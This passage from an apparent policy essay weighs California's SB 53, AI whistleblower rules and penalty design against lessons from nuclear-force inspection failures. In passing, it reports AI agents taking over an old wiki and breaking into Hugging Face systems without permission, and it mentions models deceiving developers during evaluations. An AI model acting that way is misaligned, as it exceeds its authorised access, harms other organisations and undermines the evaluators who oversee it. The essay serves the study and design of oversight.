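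If an employee shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. A court can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a fault while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The whistleblower rules define an incident slightly more broadly than the company reporting rules do, since they include theft of a model's weights that causes only property damage.

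SB 53 also does little about loyalty to friends and fear of revealing one's own misconduct, which probably both kept people silent at Malmstrom. On a small team, colleagues can often guess who made an anonymous report. The law bans retaliation for reporting a problem but does not protect people from punishment for their own part in it. Companies could treat people who come forward early more leniently, as long as this did not become an easy way to escape punishment for serious misconduct.

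It is too early to say how well the protections work. From January 2027, the state attorney general must publish anonymized information about whistleblower reports every year. National Law Review notes that the Office of Emergency Services will start producing similar summaries of critical incidents at the same time. A lack of reports would be hard to interpret, as it was when nobody at the other two missile wings admitted knowing of any cheating.

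### Dropping checks that find nothing

Nuclear units spent many hours on paper files that provided no new information. Some AI tests also stop being useful, usually because models have become too good at them. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had reached this point. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test can show that a model has an ability but not how far it extends.

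A safety check that finds nothing is harder to judge, because the check may be useless, the models may be safe, or the check may be preventing the fault it looks for. Thirty inspections in a row without a finding are still consistent, at the 95 percent level, with a fault in almost one inspection in ten. That record is a good reason to stop checking document formatting, but not to stop checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

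Companies can also use planted faults to test their checks. A company should repair or replace a check that misses most of them, and could run a check less often if it finds nearly all of them but no real faults. AI companies have less need than nuclear units to cut checks, because a computer can run most of them without taking anyone away from other work. Cutting checks would mainly save the time of the experts who have to interpret the results. Anthropic's August report, for example, was 186 pages long and is of little use unless someone reads it carefully.

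Companies may also be tempted to drop the checks that give them bad results. SB 53 requires them to justify changes to their frameworks, which should discourage this. But the requirement might also lead a cautious company to keep worthless tests, as nuclear commanders kept extra PRP checks to protect themselves.

### Should regulators punish bad results?

These remedies all work less well if people expect to suffer for the faults they reveal. Some argue that punishing every bad result teaches companies to hide problems or avoid looking for them. Others argue that some AI failures would be so harmful that the public should accept almost none of them, and that a company that can't prevent them should not be building the system.

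Recent events give both sides some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with revealing alarming problems that it did not have to disclose. If regulators had fined it for each one, it might well have disclosed less in its next report. According to Moody, however, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, and the company seems to have known for months before the incident became public. This suggests that companies may stay silent even when they face no obvious legal penalty.

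Legal trouble also followed OpenAI's disclosures. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced in late September that it was demanding information from the company for an investigation that included the Hugging Face break-in. In November the state sued OpenAI. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims as well as of developing models that could endanger the public. Other companies might conclude from the suit that openness is dangerous. Punishing false claims gives companies a reason to be honest, but punishing them for a danger they reported themselves could give them a reason to hide it.

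A simple model shows what matters. Suppose that reporting a fault costs a company R, that a hidden fault becomes known with probability q, and that the company then loses H. If it considers only its own interests, it will report the fault when:

R < qH

Suppose reporting a fault would cost a company $50 million (R), mostly from a delayed release, and hiding it would cost $100 million in lawsuits and lost trust (H) if it came out. If the chance of it coming out (q) is 20 percent, hiding the fault has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company saves money by staying quiet. Reporting would make financial sense only if that chance were above 50 percent. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would barely change this. Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators raise q, penalties for concealment raise H, and lenient treatment of honest reports lowers R.

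The case for near-zero tolerance is strongest for failures that nobody can undo. If AI agents carried out a million tasks a day and one in every 100 million tasks caused a catastrophe, there would be a catastrophe about every 100 days. An excellent failure rate for writing emails would be intolerable for controlling a power grid. Supporters of strict standards can also point to the Minot flight, where small, familiar shortcuts led the Air Force to lose control of nuclear weapons.

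Regulators can satisfy much of both arguments by treating different events differently:

| What happened | Response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A test finds a dangerous ability | Stronger safeguards, or no release | None for the result itself |
| A model makes a minor error that causes no harm | Record it and look for patterns | None |
| A model gets past a safeguard, and the company reports it promptly | Pause the affected use, investigate and repair | Compensation for any harm; otherwise lenient |
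| A company hides a serious failure or lies about it | Independent investigation | Severe |
| A company knowingly releases a model that fails a critical safety test | Stop the release | Severe |

The Air Force's Boldface list makes a similar distinction. An AI company could have a short list of failures that always stop a release, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, and accept some errors on less serious tests.

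SB 53 follows part of this approach. The law does not count it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior, so evaluators can look for the worst behavior without creating a legal problem. It also excuses mistaken statements a company made reasonably and in good faith.

But SB 53 doesn't fully separate reporting from punishment. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general can pass them to other authorities and is the only one who can sue for penalties under the law. A company that reports its own failure isn't guaranteed leniency. US aviation has gone further since the 1970s. Pilots can report unintentional mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who report in time. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

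People would still disagree about which failures are grave. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, but the agents showed they could break into another company's systems without permission. One observer could call it a harmless near-miss, and another could see it as a reason to stop using such agents. The company whose agents broke in shouldn't be the only one to judge how grave the failure was, because it has an interest in calling it minor.

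Even a perfect reporting system would leave companies some reason to hide their worst test results. If a test shows that a model is too dangerous to release, the company has to delay it, and the delay may cost far more than any fine. Regulators can waive the fine for a company that reports the result, but they can't allow the release just to reward honesty. Someone other than the company therefore needs to be able to find these results.
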